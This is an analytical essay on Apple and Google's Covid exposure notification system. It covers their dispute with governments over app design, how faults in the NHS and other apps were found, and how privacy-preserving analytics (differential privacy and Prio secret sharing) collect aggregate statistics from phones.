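In April 2021 Apple and Google enforced their rules against a government by blocking an update to the NHS Covid app. People in England and Wales could already use the app to scan a QR code when they entered a restaurant or shop. The phone kept the list of visits, and if a local authority flagged a venue as a hotspot, the phone checked its list and warned its owner. The health department wanted people who tested positive to upload their lists, with their consent, so that warnings could go out without waiting for a local official. Silicon Republic's *Why have Apple and Google blocked the NHS Covid app update?* gives 8 April as the planned release date.

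Apple and Google blocked the update. The department said only that the feature had been "delayed", and neither company had replied to a request for comment when Meyer (2021) reported the story in *Apple and Google flex privacy muscles*. England and Wales kept the old check-in feature. Scotland had no such clash because it had put the feature in a separate app, which had let people share their visit histories since December.

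It is not obvious which rule the update broke. Silicon Republic cites Google and Apple's *Exposure Notification FAQ v1.1*, according to which the system does not share location data from a user's device with the health authority. That sentence describes the companies' own system, not what an app may add to it. Google's terms of May 2020 forbade apps to request the location permission or to collect device information that tracks a user's precise location. A list of posters that somebody has chosen to scan fits that wording only loosely, but it is closer to what the terms were meant to prevent, since a dated list of pubs and shops reveals a good deal about a person. The companies interpreted the rule themselves, and Google's terms for foreign governments left open which country's law and courts would apply to a dispute.

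Apple and Google closed the whole system in September 2023. They had said from the start that they would disable it region by region once it was no longer needed. The US attorneys general had asked Apple to pledge to remove the apps when the national emergency ended. Apple replied that governments and health authorities were best placed to judge when the apps had served their purpose, and that it would work with them on the timing. *Digital sovereignty*, by the consultancy Public Digital, points out that the companies still kept the power to switch the system off.

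### Did governments have a choice?

Chatham House makes the fullest case that the companies' conduct was illegitimate. In outline, it argues that Apple and Google withheld a technology the apps needed until governments accepted their preferred design. It holds that this design choice was a choice about public health policy, which should be made by people who answer to the public, not by two unelected and unaccountable companies. On this view, the resulting policy lacked legitimacy whether or not the central design was better.

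Governments had other options at the first step, so Chatham House's claim that they "had no choice but to comply" is not literally true. VentureBeat reported that existing apps could continue outside the new system, and France took that option. A government could also build no app and spend the money on human contact tracers. Apple took nothing away from anyone, because its limit on background Bluetooth predated the pandemic.

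But the limit was meant to stop covert commercial tracking, which hardly explains why Apple lifted it for one kind of government app and not another. Being free to build an app is also of little use if the app fails when the phone is locked. The Correspondent describes how North Dakota launched its own app, Care19, three days before the companies announced theirs, then found it would have to meet their specifications to benefit from their operating systems. Latvia adopted the interface, but one of its representatives still compared talking to the companies to running into a brick wall.

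Veale, by contrast, objects that states could have compelled Apple and Google by law, as they can any other business, but none seriously tried. "Sovereignty was mourned before any of its traditional tools were even reached for," Veale writes. Politicians instead negotiated with the two companies as if they were foreign powers.

This is a fair criticism of France or Germany, and more so of the EU as a whole. It is less fair to Latvia, which would have had little leverage alone, and in any country a new law might have arrived after the wave of infections that the app was meant to slow. Chatham House's description is therefore close to the truth for small countries. Large countries had another option, but it had serious drawbacks, and most of them did not take it.

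### Was it a decision about health?

The public health professionals Chatham House interviewed all agreed that central data was essential for epidemiology. They saw the central design as putting the collective good of controlling the pandemic above an individualist view of privacy. Nick Coatsworth, Australia's deputy chief medical officer, objected on more practical grounds that the companies' model cut out the human contact tracer.

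Sharon (2020), in *Blind-sided by privacy*, turns this into a more general argument, using the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of separate spheres. Walzer holds that inequality within one area of life, such as business or education, can be acceptable, but that it becomes a form of tyranny when people use their advantage in one area to dominate another. Sharon argues that Apple and Google earned their position in digital technology fairly, but that this gave them no standing in medicine, where epidemiological expertise should count, or in politics, where democratic accountability should. Respecting privacy does not solve this problem, and may even make it easier for the companies to move into these areas, because people who would normally object welcome the privacy protections instead.

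Sharon's evidence includes the work of human tracers, who judge which contacts matter, win people's trust and check that someone in quarantine has food in the house. A Bluetooth signal can't do any of this, and it passes through walls that would stop the virus. These limits apply nearly as much to the NHS's first app as to the one that replaced it. The objection specific to Apple and Google is that their design prevented the use of a central server, which some health officials wanted so that they could supervise the warnings and hold back false alarms.

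Defenders of the companies reply that many experts wanted this design. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees privacy in EU institutions, welcomed the announcement at once. The European Parliament called for decentralised apps on 17 April. Marcel Salathé, one of the researchers behind DP-3T, called the decision to support the interface "a no-brainer", since the interface contained most of what the researchers had proposed. On this view, the companies adopted a published academic protocol with wide support rather than imposing an ideology of their own.

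The support was real, but it can't have authorised the decision, because the companies announced their system a week before the Parliament's vote and ten days before the researchers published their joint statement. The researchers were also mostly experts in privacy and security, who could judge how much a server might reveal but had no special expertise in how much epidemiologists needed to know. Chatham House's interviewees, however, overstated their case. Britain's decentralised app cut cases substantially, as Kendall reports, so central data was useful for tuning the warnings but not essential to an effective app.

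### One interface for every government

Chatham House concludes that people accountable to the public should make such a decision. The companies' answer concerned governments without that accountability. An interface in every iPhone and Android phone is available in every country where people use those phones, so a function that lets the NHS collect lists of contacts would also let a secret police force collect them. According to Chatham House, the companies said that allowing such a function would set an undesirable precedent. Public Digital adds that the companies did not want to judge which governments had good enough human rights records to be trusted with the data.

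SCL, an organisation for technology lawyers, extends the point beyond health, arguing that a company that yields to one government over a pandemic invites others to ask for the same over terrorism or national security. If correct, this is a good reason to adopt a single strict design and enforce it in code.

SCL itself gives some reasons for doubt, noting that both companies do business in authoritarian states and have bowed to political pressure from Russia, so their resistance was selective. They also made some judgments about governments, since Apple verified every health authority before giving it access. In principle, they could have opened a further function only to countries with an independent data protection regulator and a law against police use. That would have been slow and contentious, and it would have meant grading governments. By refusing to do it, the companies gave Germany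 the same rules that they thought suitable for a dictatorship.

### How good was the privacy?

The defence of the companies assumes that they protected privacy well, which one early critic doubted. On 11 April 2020, a day after the announcement, the computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman called for people to stop the platform. According to Sharon's summary, he objected that building contact tracing into the operating system creates a dormant capacity for mass surveillance, with the data under Apple's and Google's control. He also argued that somebody could easily convert the platform into a centralised system, and that a malicious app might be able to learn whom an infected person had met.

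Some of the danger Hoepman described already existed, because the maker of an operating system can do more or less what it likes with a phone, including recording which other phones are nearby. But the tools to do this were now built, tested and present on a vast number of phones. The companies had also moved the most sensitive part of the process into the operating system, where outsiders find code harder to examine than in an app. Hoepman's objections are about what the system could become, not whether it already leaked data, which only an audit could determine.

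### Whether the result justifies the method

Even if the design was sound and Europe was better off with it, that does not show that the companies were right to insist. Apple could have preferred central designs in April 2020 and opened background Bluetooth only to apps that uploaded lists of contacts. Switzerland, Austria and Estonia, which backed DP-3T, would then have had as little recourse as Germany had. Anyone who defends the companies because the result was good would have to condemn them in that case for the same use of power.

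Public Digital explains why the good result was partly luck. The companies decided as businesses that had to keep their customers' trust, whereas a government has to keep its citizens' trust. In 2020 customers and citizens both wanted privacy, but their interests could easily diverge over a different feature.

The British government also fell short on democratic procedure. It put its first app into use without the impact assessment that data protection law requires, and leaked advice suggested that ministers could gain the ability to identify people in the data. In April 2020 Lilian Edwards, another contributor to *Data Justice and COVID-19*, led the drafting of a bill that would have made it unlawful to force anyone to install the app or show its contents. The government insisted that no new law was necessary. Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, which campaigned for the decentralised design,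 said a year later that people should worry about both the companies' ability to block a government and the government's appetite for personal data. Meyer sums up privacy advocates' view as a choice of the lesser evil.

Still, the public had ways to respond to ministers' actions. Members of the House of Lords learned the cost of the failed app within days of its cancellation, and Singapore's parliament restricted police access to tracing data after an outcry. Apple sent a long, courteous reply to the attorneys general who wrote to it, but conceded almost nothing beyond its existing policy.

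The good result therefore supports the design strongly, but gives less support to letting two companies choose it. In April 2020 the companies could plead urgency, since governments were about to launch apps and somebody had to decide quickly what phones would permit. That excuse was weaker by April 2021, because the NHS was asking for a voluntary upload and the companies had had a year to agree with governments on who should interpret the rules. Sharon wants conditions for this kind of corporate involvement set in advance, in law, professional practice and oversight, but nobody had set any by the time the NHS submitted its update.

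## How were faults found in the decentralised apps?

From 24 September to 29 October 2020, the first five weeks after its launch, the NHS COVID-19 app used the wrong threshold for deciding whom to tell to isolate. Some users who had been close enough to a patient to need a warning never got one. Britain had by then moved to the decentralised system from Apple and Google, so no server held a record of those users' contacts. The private design may therefore seem to blame for the failure, or at least for how long it lasted.

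### The risk score

The app scored each contact with a patient on estimated distance, duration and how infectious the patient was. *Witness Statement of Simon Thompson* (Thompson, 2025), by the app's managing director at the time, gives the rough target as two metres or less for at least 15 minutes.

The developers added infectiousness to the app's scoring at the national launch. Sidhu and Appleton (2020), in *How the NHS COVID-19 app is making the most of cutting-edge global technology*, explain that patients entered the date their symptoms began, and the app treated them as most infectious on that day and less so on the days around it. The developers planned to lower the threshold from 900 to 180 to allow for the new factor, presumably because it made most scores smaller, but the threshold was still 900 when the factor went live. As a result, a contact that scored 500 should have triggered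 an instruction to isolate, but the app sent none.

The version released on 29 October estimated distance better and set the threshold at 120. That figure is not directly comparable with 180 because the scoring method had changed. Sidhu and Appleton, who led work on the app, admitted the missed change far into a long post about the technology, without saying why it happened or when anyone noticed. The government's press release of the same day, *NHS COVID-19 app updates across England and Wales*, gave rising infections as the reason for the lower threshold and did not mention that it was five weeks late. The Sunday Times then reported the error, quoting an official who called the number of warnings sent since launch "shockingly low". Android users were among the worst affected, according to HuffPost UK.

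The British app also had only one level of warning, so a user who scored 500 could not receive a lower-level one. Germany's app used the same Apple and Google system but gave an amber warning for lower-risk contacts (Fraser, 2025, *Witness Statement of Professor Christophe Fraser*).

### Ghost notifications

Many users did see a message about a possible exposure during those weeks. Apple and Google's software, rather than the app, displayed it when a phone found a match and began to calculate the risk. If the score was below the threshold, the app sent nothing further, and the message often vanished when the user tapped it. Users found these "ghost" notifications worrying and confusing. On 13 October the team added a follow-up message saying that no action was needed, and the 29 October version stopped the ghost notifications.

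Each ghost meant that a phone had been near a patient's phone but the app had scored the contact too low for a warning. Because the threshold was five times too high, some people who got ghosts should have been told to isolate. Complaints about ghosts could not have proved this, since a correctly set app would also have produced many of them for brief or distant contacts. But a high ratio of ghosts to real warnings would have been a good reason to check the threshold. The team treated the ghosts as a wording problem, and its follow-up message wrongly reassured anyone whose contact scored between 180 and 900.

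### What officials could count

In early November Digital Health reported that nobody knew how many people the app had told to isolate. ITPro's *NHS COVID-19 app failed to ask users to self-isolate*, citing The Times, said that officials had refused to reveal the number. ITPro's account is more likely to be right, because the system could count its warnings. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) describes how each phone requested permission from a central NHS server before it showed a warning. Each active app also sent the server one packet of data a day, which contained nothing to identify the user. The official who found the numbers shockingly low had presumably seen such a count.

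Nobody could count the warnings that the app had failed to send, so press reports that the error affected "thousands" of people were guesses. A phone with a score of 500 showed no warning, so it requested no permission. The score stayed on the phone, which deleted its record of encounters after a while, so much of the evidence from the launch was gone by late October.

The department did later publish figures on the app, as the statistics regulator acknowledged in August 2021 (Humpherson, 2021, *Ed Humpherson to Lucy Vickers*). The public inquiry into the pandemic reported on testing and tracing in November 2026, and its recommendations include better data collection, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*.

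### Was the privacy design to blame?

The decentralised design made the damage harder to measure and repair. With a central server, staff could have looked at the scores of all contacts and seen how many serious contacts fell just short of the threshold. Once they had found the mistake, they could have recalculated the scores and warned the people they had missed.

It did not cause the mistake, though, and it did little to hide it. The team had decided on one number and released another, and comparing the two would have revealed the error. So would an ordinary test in which testers left two phones two metres apart for 20 minutes, reported one owner as a patient whose symptoms began a few days earlier, and checked whether the other phone gave a warning. The test case needed to be borderline like this, because a long, close contact with somebody at the peak of infectiousness might have passed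 even the wrong threshold. Neither the comparison nor the test would have involved a real user's data.

The number of warnings was a third chance to catch the fault. England and Wales were the last UK countries to get an app, as Digital Health noted, so staff could have asked the others how many warnings were normal. They could also have compared the warnings per patient with the contacts human tracers were finding per patient.

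The programme also had enough people and time. Thompson describes one team that worked on the distance algorithm and another that gave final approval to every feature, and says the finished app waited about two weeks for government approval. A release error that routine checks would have caught therefore explains the failure better than the privacy design does.

The health department answered the press reports by saying that the app was "deemed 'excellent' by international standards". Thompson also calls the algorithm's AUC (area under the curve), which was about 0.85, "excellent". The AUC is the probability that the algorithm scores a randomly chosen risky contact above a randomly chosen safe one. It does not depend on the threshold, so an app could rank every contact perfectly and still warn nobody if its threshold were higher than every score. If the department meant this measure, its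 answer did not address the press reports.

### Measuring whether the app worked

Wymant and colleagues, including Fraser and Kendall, evaluated the app from its launch to the end of 2020. About 16.5 million people used it regularly, 28% of the population of England and Wales. About 560,000 users tested positive, and 72% of them agreed to warn their contacts. The app sent about 1.7 million warnings, a little over four for each user who agreed.

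The evaluators first asked how many of the people warned were infected. They couldn't follow anyone from a warning to a test, because nothing linked one day's packet to the next from the same phone. From December, however, the packets showed whether a user who reported a positive test had recently been warned. By comparing the daily totals of warnings with the later totals of such tests, the evaluators estimated that 6% of those warned went on to test positive. The rate was similar, 6.9%, for close contacts identified by human tracers, so the app was picking out people at real risk. But the 6% is an average over everyone the app warned, so it doesn't show which kinds of contact were worth a warning. Fraser had wanted a central record to work that out.

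They then estimated the number of cases prevented in two ways. One was a model that multiplied five quantities:

cases prevented = warnings × share of those warned who were infected × share of onward infections that quarantine could still stop × adherence to quarantine × size of the chain of infection that each contact would have started

Adherence is the weakest part of the estimate, because survey figures for it ranged from 11% to over 80%. Assuming quarantine was 61% effective, the modelled estimate was 284,000 cases prevented (range 108,000 to 450,000).

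The other method compared neighbouring local authorities with similar case rates before the launch to see whether those with more app users later had fewer cases. After adjusting for income, poverty and how rural the areas were, it estimated that the app prevented 594,000 cases (317,000 to 914,000). For comparison, the two countries recorded about 1.9 million cases in the period.

The second figure may partly reflect careful behaviour in places with many users, because nobody assigned the app to some areas and withheld it from others. The first figure leaves out any effect from people keeping their distance because they knew the app was running. Wymant and colleagues think the truth probably lies between the two. Several of them had advised the department or worked for its contractors, but even the low end of each method's range is a substantial benefit.

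The same study gives a rough idea of the threshold error's effect. In the model, each additional percentage point of the population using the app cut cases by 0.33% under the first version and by 0.93% after the upgrade, though better distance estimates account for some of that improvement. The comparisons between areas are too unstable to show how much the error mattered. For the first version, they ranged from about 5% fewer cases per percentage point to 1% more.

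### California's six indicators

California launched CA Notify on the Apple and Google system in December 2020 and got much less data back than Britain had. In *Defining Key Performance Indicators for the California COVID-19 Exposure Notification System*, Aronoff-Spencer, Nebeker and Wenzel (2022) listed six things a health authority should know about such a system and tried to measure each.

| Indicator | How the team measured it | Result to 1 July 2021 |
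|---|---|---|
| Adoption | iPhone activation requests and Android downloads, scaled down by factors from Apple and Google | About 10.9 million activations; counts some people twice and includes those who later switched off |
| Retention | No reliable measure | None |
| Use | Codes that patients enter to warn their contacts | 1,654,201 sent, 446,634 claimed, 68,107 used |
| Contacts identified | Visits to a web page that only a warning links to | At least 110,000 |
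| Change in behaviour | No measure; surveys to follow | None |
| Impact | British results applied to California | More than 31,000 cases and 600 deaths prevented, which the team calls speculative |

The row on use is the most informative. California texted a code to nearly everyone who tested positive, whether or not they used CA Notify. To warn others, a user had to open the link, which claimed the code, and then agree to share it. Only 15% of users who claimed a code agreed to share it. The study's abstract says that 446,634 users "shared" their codes, but that is more than six times the number who did. The count shows where most potential warnings were lost, but not whether people had changed their minds, misunderstood the screen or run into a fault.

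Aronoff-Spencer and colleagues attribute the gaps to the platform's privacy protections. They also note that Britain, whose app ran on the same platform, could calculate the share of warned users who tested positive. Much of the difference came from what data each authority had arranged to collect. The private analytics that Apple and Google later offered did not fill California's gaps, because the added noise made the number of daily users hard to estimate.

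Canada launched its app in July 2020, but *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* could evaluate it only from 25 February 2021, when the necessary statistics began. Washington State had better data that still protected individuals, and *Evaluation of the effectiveness of Washington State's digital COVID-19 exposure notification system* used it to estimate that the system prevented 64,000 cases in a year (35,000 to 92,000).

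### The Android log

These figures measure how well the apps worked, but counting warnings could not show whether the apps kept their promises about privacy. AppCensus, a firm that tests software for privacy faults, examined the Apple and Google system under a contract with the US Department of Homeland Security. In February 2021 it found that Android phones were writing contact-tracing data to the system log, a running record that engineers use to diagnose crashes.

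AppCensus' *Why Google Should Stop Logging Contact-Tracing Data* explains that Google's software logged every code the phone broadcast or received, along with the Bluetooth address of the phone that sent each received code. Apps from the Play Store can't read this log, but some apps preinstalled by phone makers and network operators can. On one Xiaomi phone, 54 of the 77 preinstalled apps that AppCensus identified had permission to read it, and on one Samsung phone 89 of 131 did.

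A company that collected such logs could compare a phone's own codes with the published keys of patients and learn whether its owner had reported an infection. With logs from many phones, it could work out who had been near whom, which was the social graph critics had feared a central server would reveal. It could add locations from existing databases that link Bluetooth addresses to places. iPhone owners were also exposed, because nearby Android phones logged their codes.

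AppCensus found no app that had gathered the data and no similar fault on the iPhone. It called the problem an implementation error, not a flaw in decentralised tracing. Joel Reardon, one of its founders, said Google could fix it by deleting a single line of code.

AppCensus reported the fault to Google on 19 February. According to emails The Markup obtained for *Google Promised Its Contact Tracing App Was Completely Private* (2021), Google replied in March that the fault did not merit a reward and that it would decide whether to change anything. The story appeared on 27 April. Google said it had started on a fix immediately and had been rolling out the update for several weeks. AppCensus said Google had dismissed its concerns until The Markup asked for comment.

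### What each discovery depended on

Users could see the ghost notifications, so their complaints revealed that fault. They could not notice a warning that failed to appear, so finding the threshold error required a count of warnings or a test. The government had the count, and at least one official thought it was too low, but the correction came only with the next version of the app.

A later fault in the NHS app could instead cause too many warnings. According to official guidance, the app looked for contacts in the two days before a patient's positive test, but it could go back five days. The Week's *Thousands told to self-isolate in Covid app pinging error, claims Whitehall whistleblower* reported in August 2021 that thousands of people may have isolated unnecessarily as a result. The public learned the scale of this from an insider, whose account the department did not challenge. Testing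 the app with a contact from four days before a positive test would have exposed the fault at once, but counting warnings would have helped little, since a high number looks normal when infections are rising.

Finding the Android fault depended on outside inspection. The apps behaved normally, and the health authorities' figures would have looked the same without the fault, so someone had to read the log on an actual phone. AppCensus did this on phones anyone could buy.

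## How can many devices be measured without exposing any one of them?

A national tally of the risk scores on users' phones would have revealed that the NHS app's threshold was wrong. The simplest way to get one is for every phone to send in its score, but the health authority would then know which phones had been near a patient. The decentralised design was meant to prevent that.

Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA)* (2021) describes a way to collect such tallies without reading anyone's score. The method combines differential privacy with Prio, a form of secure aggregation that Dan Boneh and Henry Corrigan-Gibbs invented at Stanford in 2017. Both companies have since used related methods to study how people use AI on their phones.

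### From one phone to a total

Suppose Ben lives in an American state that uses ENPA, and his phone showed him one warning today. The phone sends nothing unless Ben and the state's health authority have both agreed to take part. Ben can change his mind later in the phone's settings.

ENPA divides the possible values of each metric into intervals. Suppose the intervals for daily warnings are none, one, and two or more. Ben's phone puts a 1 in the interval that fits and a 0 in the others, which gives (0, 1, 0). It does the same for other metrics, such as the risk scores it has calculated, and joins the results into one row of zeros and ones.

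The phone then flips each entry, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, with probability

1 / (e^ε + 1)

Here e is about 2.718 and ε is the privacy parameter. ENPA sets ε at 8, which makes e^ε about 2,981, so a phone flips one entry in 2,982 on average. Ben's three entries will almost always stay unchanged. At ε = 1 the phone would flip 27% of its entries, and at ε = 0 it would flip half of them, leaving pure noise.

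Flipping is not enough by itself. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026), a draft specification for protocols of this kind, explains that a curious collector can still make a good guess at each person's data when there is only a little noise, but that adding a lot makes the totals unreliable. ENPA therefore adds little noise and hides the individual reports by splitting them.

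Ben's phone splits his entry of 1 into two shares by working modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The phone picks a random number from 0 to 16, say 11, as the first share. The second share is 1 − 11 = −10, which is 7 modulo 17. The shares add up to 18, which leaves a remainder of 1. Either share alone is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 16, whatever the entry was, so it reveals nothing about it.

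With two more phones, the sums look like this:

| | Entry | Share for server A | Share for server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's phone | 1 | 11 | 7 |
| Second phone | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Third phone | 1 | 14 | 4 |
| Sum modulo 17 | 2 | 13 | 6 |

Server A publishes 13 and server B publishes 6. Those add up to 19, which is 2 modulo 17, the correct number of phones with a 1. Neither server has seen any phone's entry. The real modulus is far larger than 17, so that the total doesn't wrap round when there are many phones.

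Secret shares give cheats an opening. Someone with a modified phone could share the number 5,000 in place of a 1, and neither server would notice, since shares of any number look random. Each report therefore includes a proof that every entry x satisfies

x(x − 1) = 0

The product x(x − 1) is zero only when x is 0 or 1. To prove that every entry is 0 or 1, the phone constructs a polynomial f that equals the entries at certain fixed points, and a polynomial g that equals the entries minus one at the same points. Their product, h, is zero at all those points if every entry is 0 or 1. The phone gives each server a share of the information that defines f, g and h, and the servers themselves set h to zero at the fixed points.

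The servers then evaluate their shares at a random point r, exchange the results, and check that f(r) × g(r) = h(r). If the phone cheated, f × g and h are different polynomials, which agree at only a few points, so the check almost certainly fails. The phone also mixes random values into f and g, so the numbers the servers exchange reveal nothing about the entries.

The proof shows only that entries are valid, not that they are true. A modified phone can still report a warning that never appeared, or put a 1 in every interval. But each report can change each count by at most one.

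### Who held the shares

Five organisations handled the reports in the United States. Apple and Google each ran an intake server for their own phones. The server checked that a report came from a genuine device, removed the network address and exact upload time, and passed on two encrypted shares it could not read. One share went to the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a nonprofit, and the other to the National Cancer Institute, part of the National Institutes of Health. Both organisations checked the proofs and added up their own shares. MITRE, a research nonprofit, combined the two sums and showed the totals to the health authority. It discarded any batch in which ISRG and the institute had accepted different reports.

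The design protects individuals only if ISRG and the National Cancer Institute never pool their shares. If they did, they could read every report, and at ε = 8 each report is very close to the true data. They would still need an intake server's help to link a report to a particular phone.

To prevent such pooling, ISRG's Tim Geoghegan (2022) writes in *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics*, the two adding servers ran in different companies' clouds, one at Amazon and one at Google, so that nobody could reassemble the reports. A program in Amazon's cloud had to exchange credentials four times before it could read a file in Google's, and an error in setting up any of the accounts could have undone the protection. ISRG reported that it had aggregated more than two billion device metrics, at a time when eleven states and Washington, D.C. were using ENPA.

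### Correcting for the flips

MITRE's raw totals are too high for rare events, because some phones turn a 0 into a 1. Since the flip rate is public, the health authority can remove the expected effect. If n phones report and the raw count for an interval is c, then

estimate = ((e^ε + 1) × c − n) / (e^ε − 1)

Suppose 10 million phones take part and 1,000 of them have a particular fault. On average, about 3,353 healthy phones flip their 0 to a 1, and nearly all the faulty phones keep their 1, so the raw count is about 4,353. Applying the formula to this count gives 1,000.

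The correction is right on average but not every time, because the number of flips varies by chance. The typical size of the remaining error, known as the standard error, is, for a rare fault,

standard error = √n × e^(ε/2) / (e^ε − 1)

For 10 million phones and ε = 8, this comes to about 58.

### The definition of differential privacy

Let M be any procedure that involves chance, such as flipping entries or adding noise to a total. Let D and D′ be two sets of data that differ only in one person's data. M satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε if, for every set S of possible results,

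Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Any result M publishes is at most e^ε times as likely with Ben's real data as with different data. This factor is 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 2,981 at ε = 8. Many systems use a looser version that adds a small number, δ, to the right-hand side to allow for rare cases in which the limit fails.

ENPA's flipping rule meets the definition for a single entry. A phone whose true entry is 1 sends a 1 with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1), and a phone whose true entry is 0 sends a 1 with probability 1 / (e^ε + 1). Dividing the first by the second gives exactly e^ε.

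The value of ε depends on which reports are compared. Apple and Google give ε = 8 for the whole report, which holds for one metric if Ben's report is compared with an empty one. If Ben's report is instead compared with one that places him in a different interval, two entries differ and ε doubles to 16. Judging a claim of differential privacy therefore requires knowing what counts as one person's data as well as the value of ε.

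Phones that flip their own entries provide local differential privacy, which protects their data even from the servers. The alternative, central differential privacy, is to compute an exact total and add noise once, before publication. This is much more accurate, but somebody has to handle the exact total and usually the individual data as well.

### What 10 million phones can reveal

The choice of where to add noise matters enormously for rare faults. For 10 million phones, the figures are:

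| Where the noise enters | ε | Standard error of the count | Fault on 1,000 phones | Fault on 100 phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On each phone | 8 | about 58 | Plain | Doubtful |
| On each phone | 1 | about 3,000 | Invisible | Invisible |
| Once, on the total | 1 | about 1.4 | Plain | Plain |

In the first row, a fault on 1,000 phones gives an estimate 17 standard errors above zero, which chance could not plausibly produce. A fault on 100 phones gives an estimate only 1.7 standard errors above zero. Without any fault, chance would produce an estimate that high about one time in 24, so an authority that watched 50 intervals would see about two such false alarms every day.

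The second row shows why ENPA did not use a stricter local setting. At ε = 1, a fault would have to affect around 6,000 phones to reach even two standard errors. The third row uses Laplace noise, the usual choice for central noise on a count, with a standard deviation of √2 / ε. A fault on ten phones would be visible with this noise.

ENPA gets some of the benefit of central noise without letting anybody see an exact total. Once the servers have added the reports together, Ben's 1 is mixed with more than 3,000 false ones from other phones, and nobody can tell which is which. The published total therefore protects Ben much better than his own flips do. Apple and Google calculated by how much, and the bounds below allow a one-in-a-million chance (δ) that they do not hold:

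| Phones taking part | Standard error | ε for the published total |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.8 | below 8.00 |
| 100,000 | 5.8 | below 1.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 18 | below 0.23 |
| 10,000,000 | 58 | below 0.07 |

In a programme with only 10,000 participants, the formal guarantee is no better than the weak local guarantee. A small state would get more precise counts but give each resident less protection.

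### Why the totals cannot identify a misuser

So far the example has been a fault, where a count is all that an overseer needs. With misuse, an overseer may want a name. Suppose a company publishes, with central noise at ε = 1, how many of its users had an on-device model write phishing emails. An investigator hopes to learn from this figure whether Ben was one of them. By Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × Pr[figure, if Ben is a misuser] / Pr[figure, if he is not]

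Differential privacy caps the last fraction at e^ε, which is 2.718 here. If the investigator began with a suspicion of 1 in 100,000, the odds can rise from 1 to 99,999 to at most 2.718 to 99,999, a probability of about 2.7 in 100,000. The cap holds even if the investigator knows everything about all the other users and has unlimited computing power.

Setting ε to 8 gives weak protection, since a suspicion of 1 in 100,000 could rise to about 1 in 35. If ISRG and the National Cancer Institute had pooled their shares, this would have been the only mathematical protection left on a single entry in Ben's report.

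The cap also covers only one release. Privacy parameters add up across releases, so 30 daily figures at ε = 1, all drawing on Ben's data, have a combined ε of up to 30. The factor can then reach about ten trillion, which is too high to give him meaningful protection. A company that wants to monitor the same people every day has to add more noise each time, ask fewer questions, or accept a weaker guarantee.

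With a differentially private count, a company can estimate that about 1,000 of its users are committing fraud and whether that number is growing, but it cannot identify them. Better statistics will not change this, because a figure that identified even one fraudster would violate the privacy guarantee for every user. A company that needs names has to get them another way.

### The people who opt out

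Washington State's verification server counted exactly how many users confirmed a positive test, but it could not count warnings. Health officials used ENPA to get an approximate count of warnings and to learn how many of the users who confirmed a positive test had received one in the previous ten days.

*Evaluation of the effectiveness of Washington State's digital COVID-19 exposure notification system* used these figures to estimate that phones generated about 1,089,000 warnings in the year to February 2022. It also estimated that the share of warned users who later reported an infection was 3.7% in spring 2021, 1.6% during the Delta wave and 2.2% during the Omicron wave.

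Only users who had opted in sent ENPA reports. The evaluators scaled the figures up to all users by assuming that those who opted in were like those who didn't. If careful people opted in more often, the estimates are biased, and correcting for noise can't fix them. In a system with a million participants, opt-in bias could easily exceed a standard error of 18. At ε = 8, incomplete participation was probably a larger obstacle to California's count of daily users than the added noise, which its team blamed.

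### Questions chosen in advance

An ENPA report contains only the measurements that somebody built into the software. Suppose the NHS had collected a histogram of risk scores in October 2020, with boundaries at 180, the intended threshold, and 900, the one in use. The middle interval would have contained many people who should have received a warning. With a single boundary at 900, the same people would have been counted as low-risk contacts, and the histogram would not have revealed the error. A team might well choose the finer intervals only if it already doubted its threshold.

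Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes the traditional arrangement, in which raw data stays on the phones and each phone answers a query with a small message designed for one purpose. These messages protect privacy because they contain so little, but for the same reason an investigator who later thinks of a better question can't use them to answer it. The phones would have to report something different, and by then they may have deleted the relevant data.

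Free text is even harder to measure. Geoghegan writes that Prio works very well for numbers with clear limits, such as how many users click a button, but less well for text that can be any length, such as web addresses. Nobody can list every possible address in advance and give each an interval.

A newer protocol, Poplar, finds text that many people share. Barnes and colleagues describe how its servers count the phones whose text begins with a given prefix. The servers can then drop the unpopular prefixes, extend the popular ones and count again until they have complete strings. They recover only strings shared by at least a chosen number of phones, so the method would miss a dangerous prompt that only three people typed.

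### Bad reports that look valid

ENPA's engineers could not investigate an odd total by opening a few raw reports, as engineers can with an ordinary telemetry system. Geoghegan explains that incorrect or corrupted intermediate outputs were deliberately indistinguishable from valid ones. If a bug put Ben's warning in the wrong interval, his report would still be a row of zeros and ones, so it would pass the proof and enter the total.

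The team had to find such bugs by testing with its own devices. A full test needed an intake server, both adding servers and two phones to simulate an encounter. These belonged to at least three organisations, which did not share a release process or even a calendar. To get predictable results, the engineers also built versions of the phone software with the random flipping switched off.

A test without flipping can't catch a mistake in the flipping code. Suppose the released software flipped one entry in 1,000 when it should have flipped one in 2,982. With 10 million phones, the correction formula would overcount faulty devices by about 6,650. Flipping too few entries would weaken everyone's privacy and hide real faults. A separate test of the flipping code could find either mistake without any user's data, so a health authority or regulator has good reason to demand an audit of that code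 before relying on private telemetry.

### What Apple learns about prompts

In 2025 Apple described how it uses local noise to study generative AI features such as Genmoji, which draws an emoji from a written description like "dinosaur in a cowboy hat". Apple polls randomly chosen phones whose owners share analytics to learn whether a particular fragment has appeared in a prompt. Each phone gives either the true answer or a random one, and the answer reaches Apple without a network address or an identifier linked to an account. Apple adds enough noise that it can discover a term only after hundreds of people have used it.

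Polling about fragments does not work for whole emails, so Apple uses invented messages to improve its email summaries. A language model writes a large set of them, such as an invitation to play tennis tomorrow. Apple turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents features such as topic, language and length, and sends the embeddings to a small number of phones. Each phone compares them with a few of its owner's recent emails and reports, with noise, which invented message is closest.

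Real emails never leave the phone, and Apple sees only which invented messages phones chose most often. It can then write variations on those messages, such as an invitation to play football, and run another round. Apple uses the final set to train or test the model that writes the summaries.

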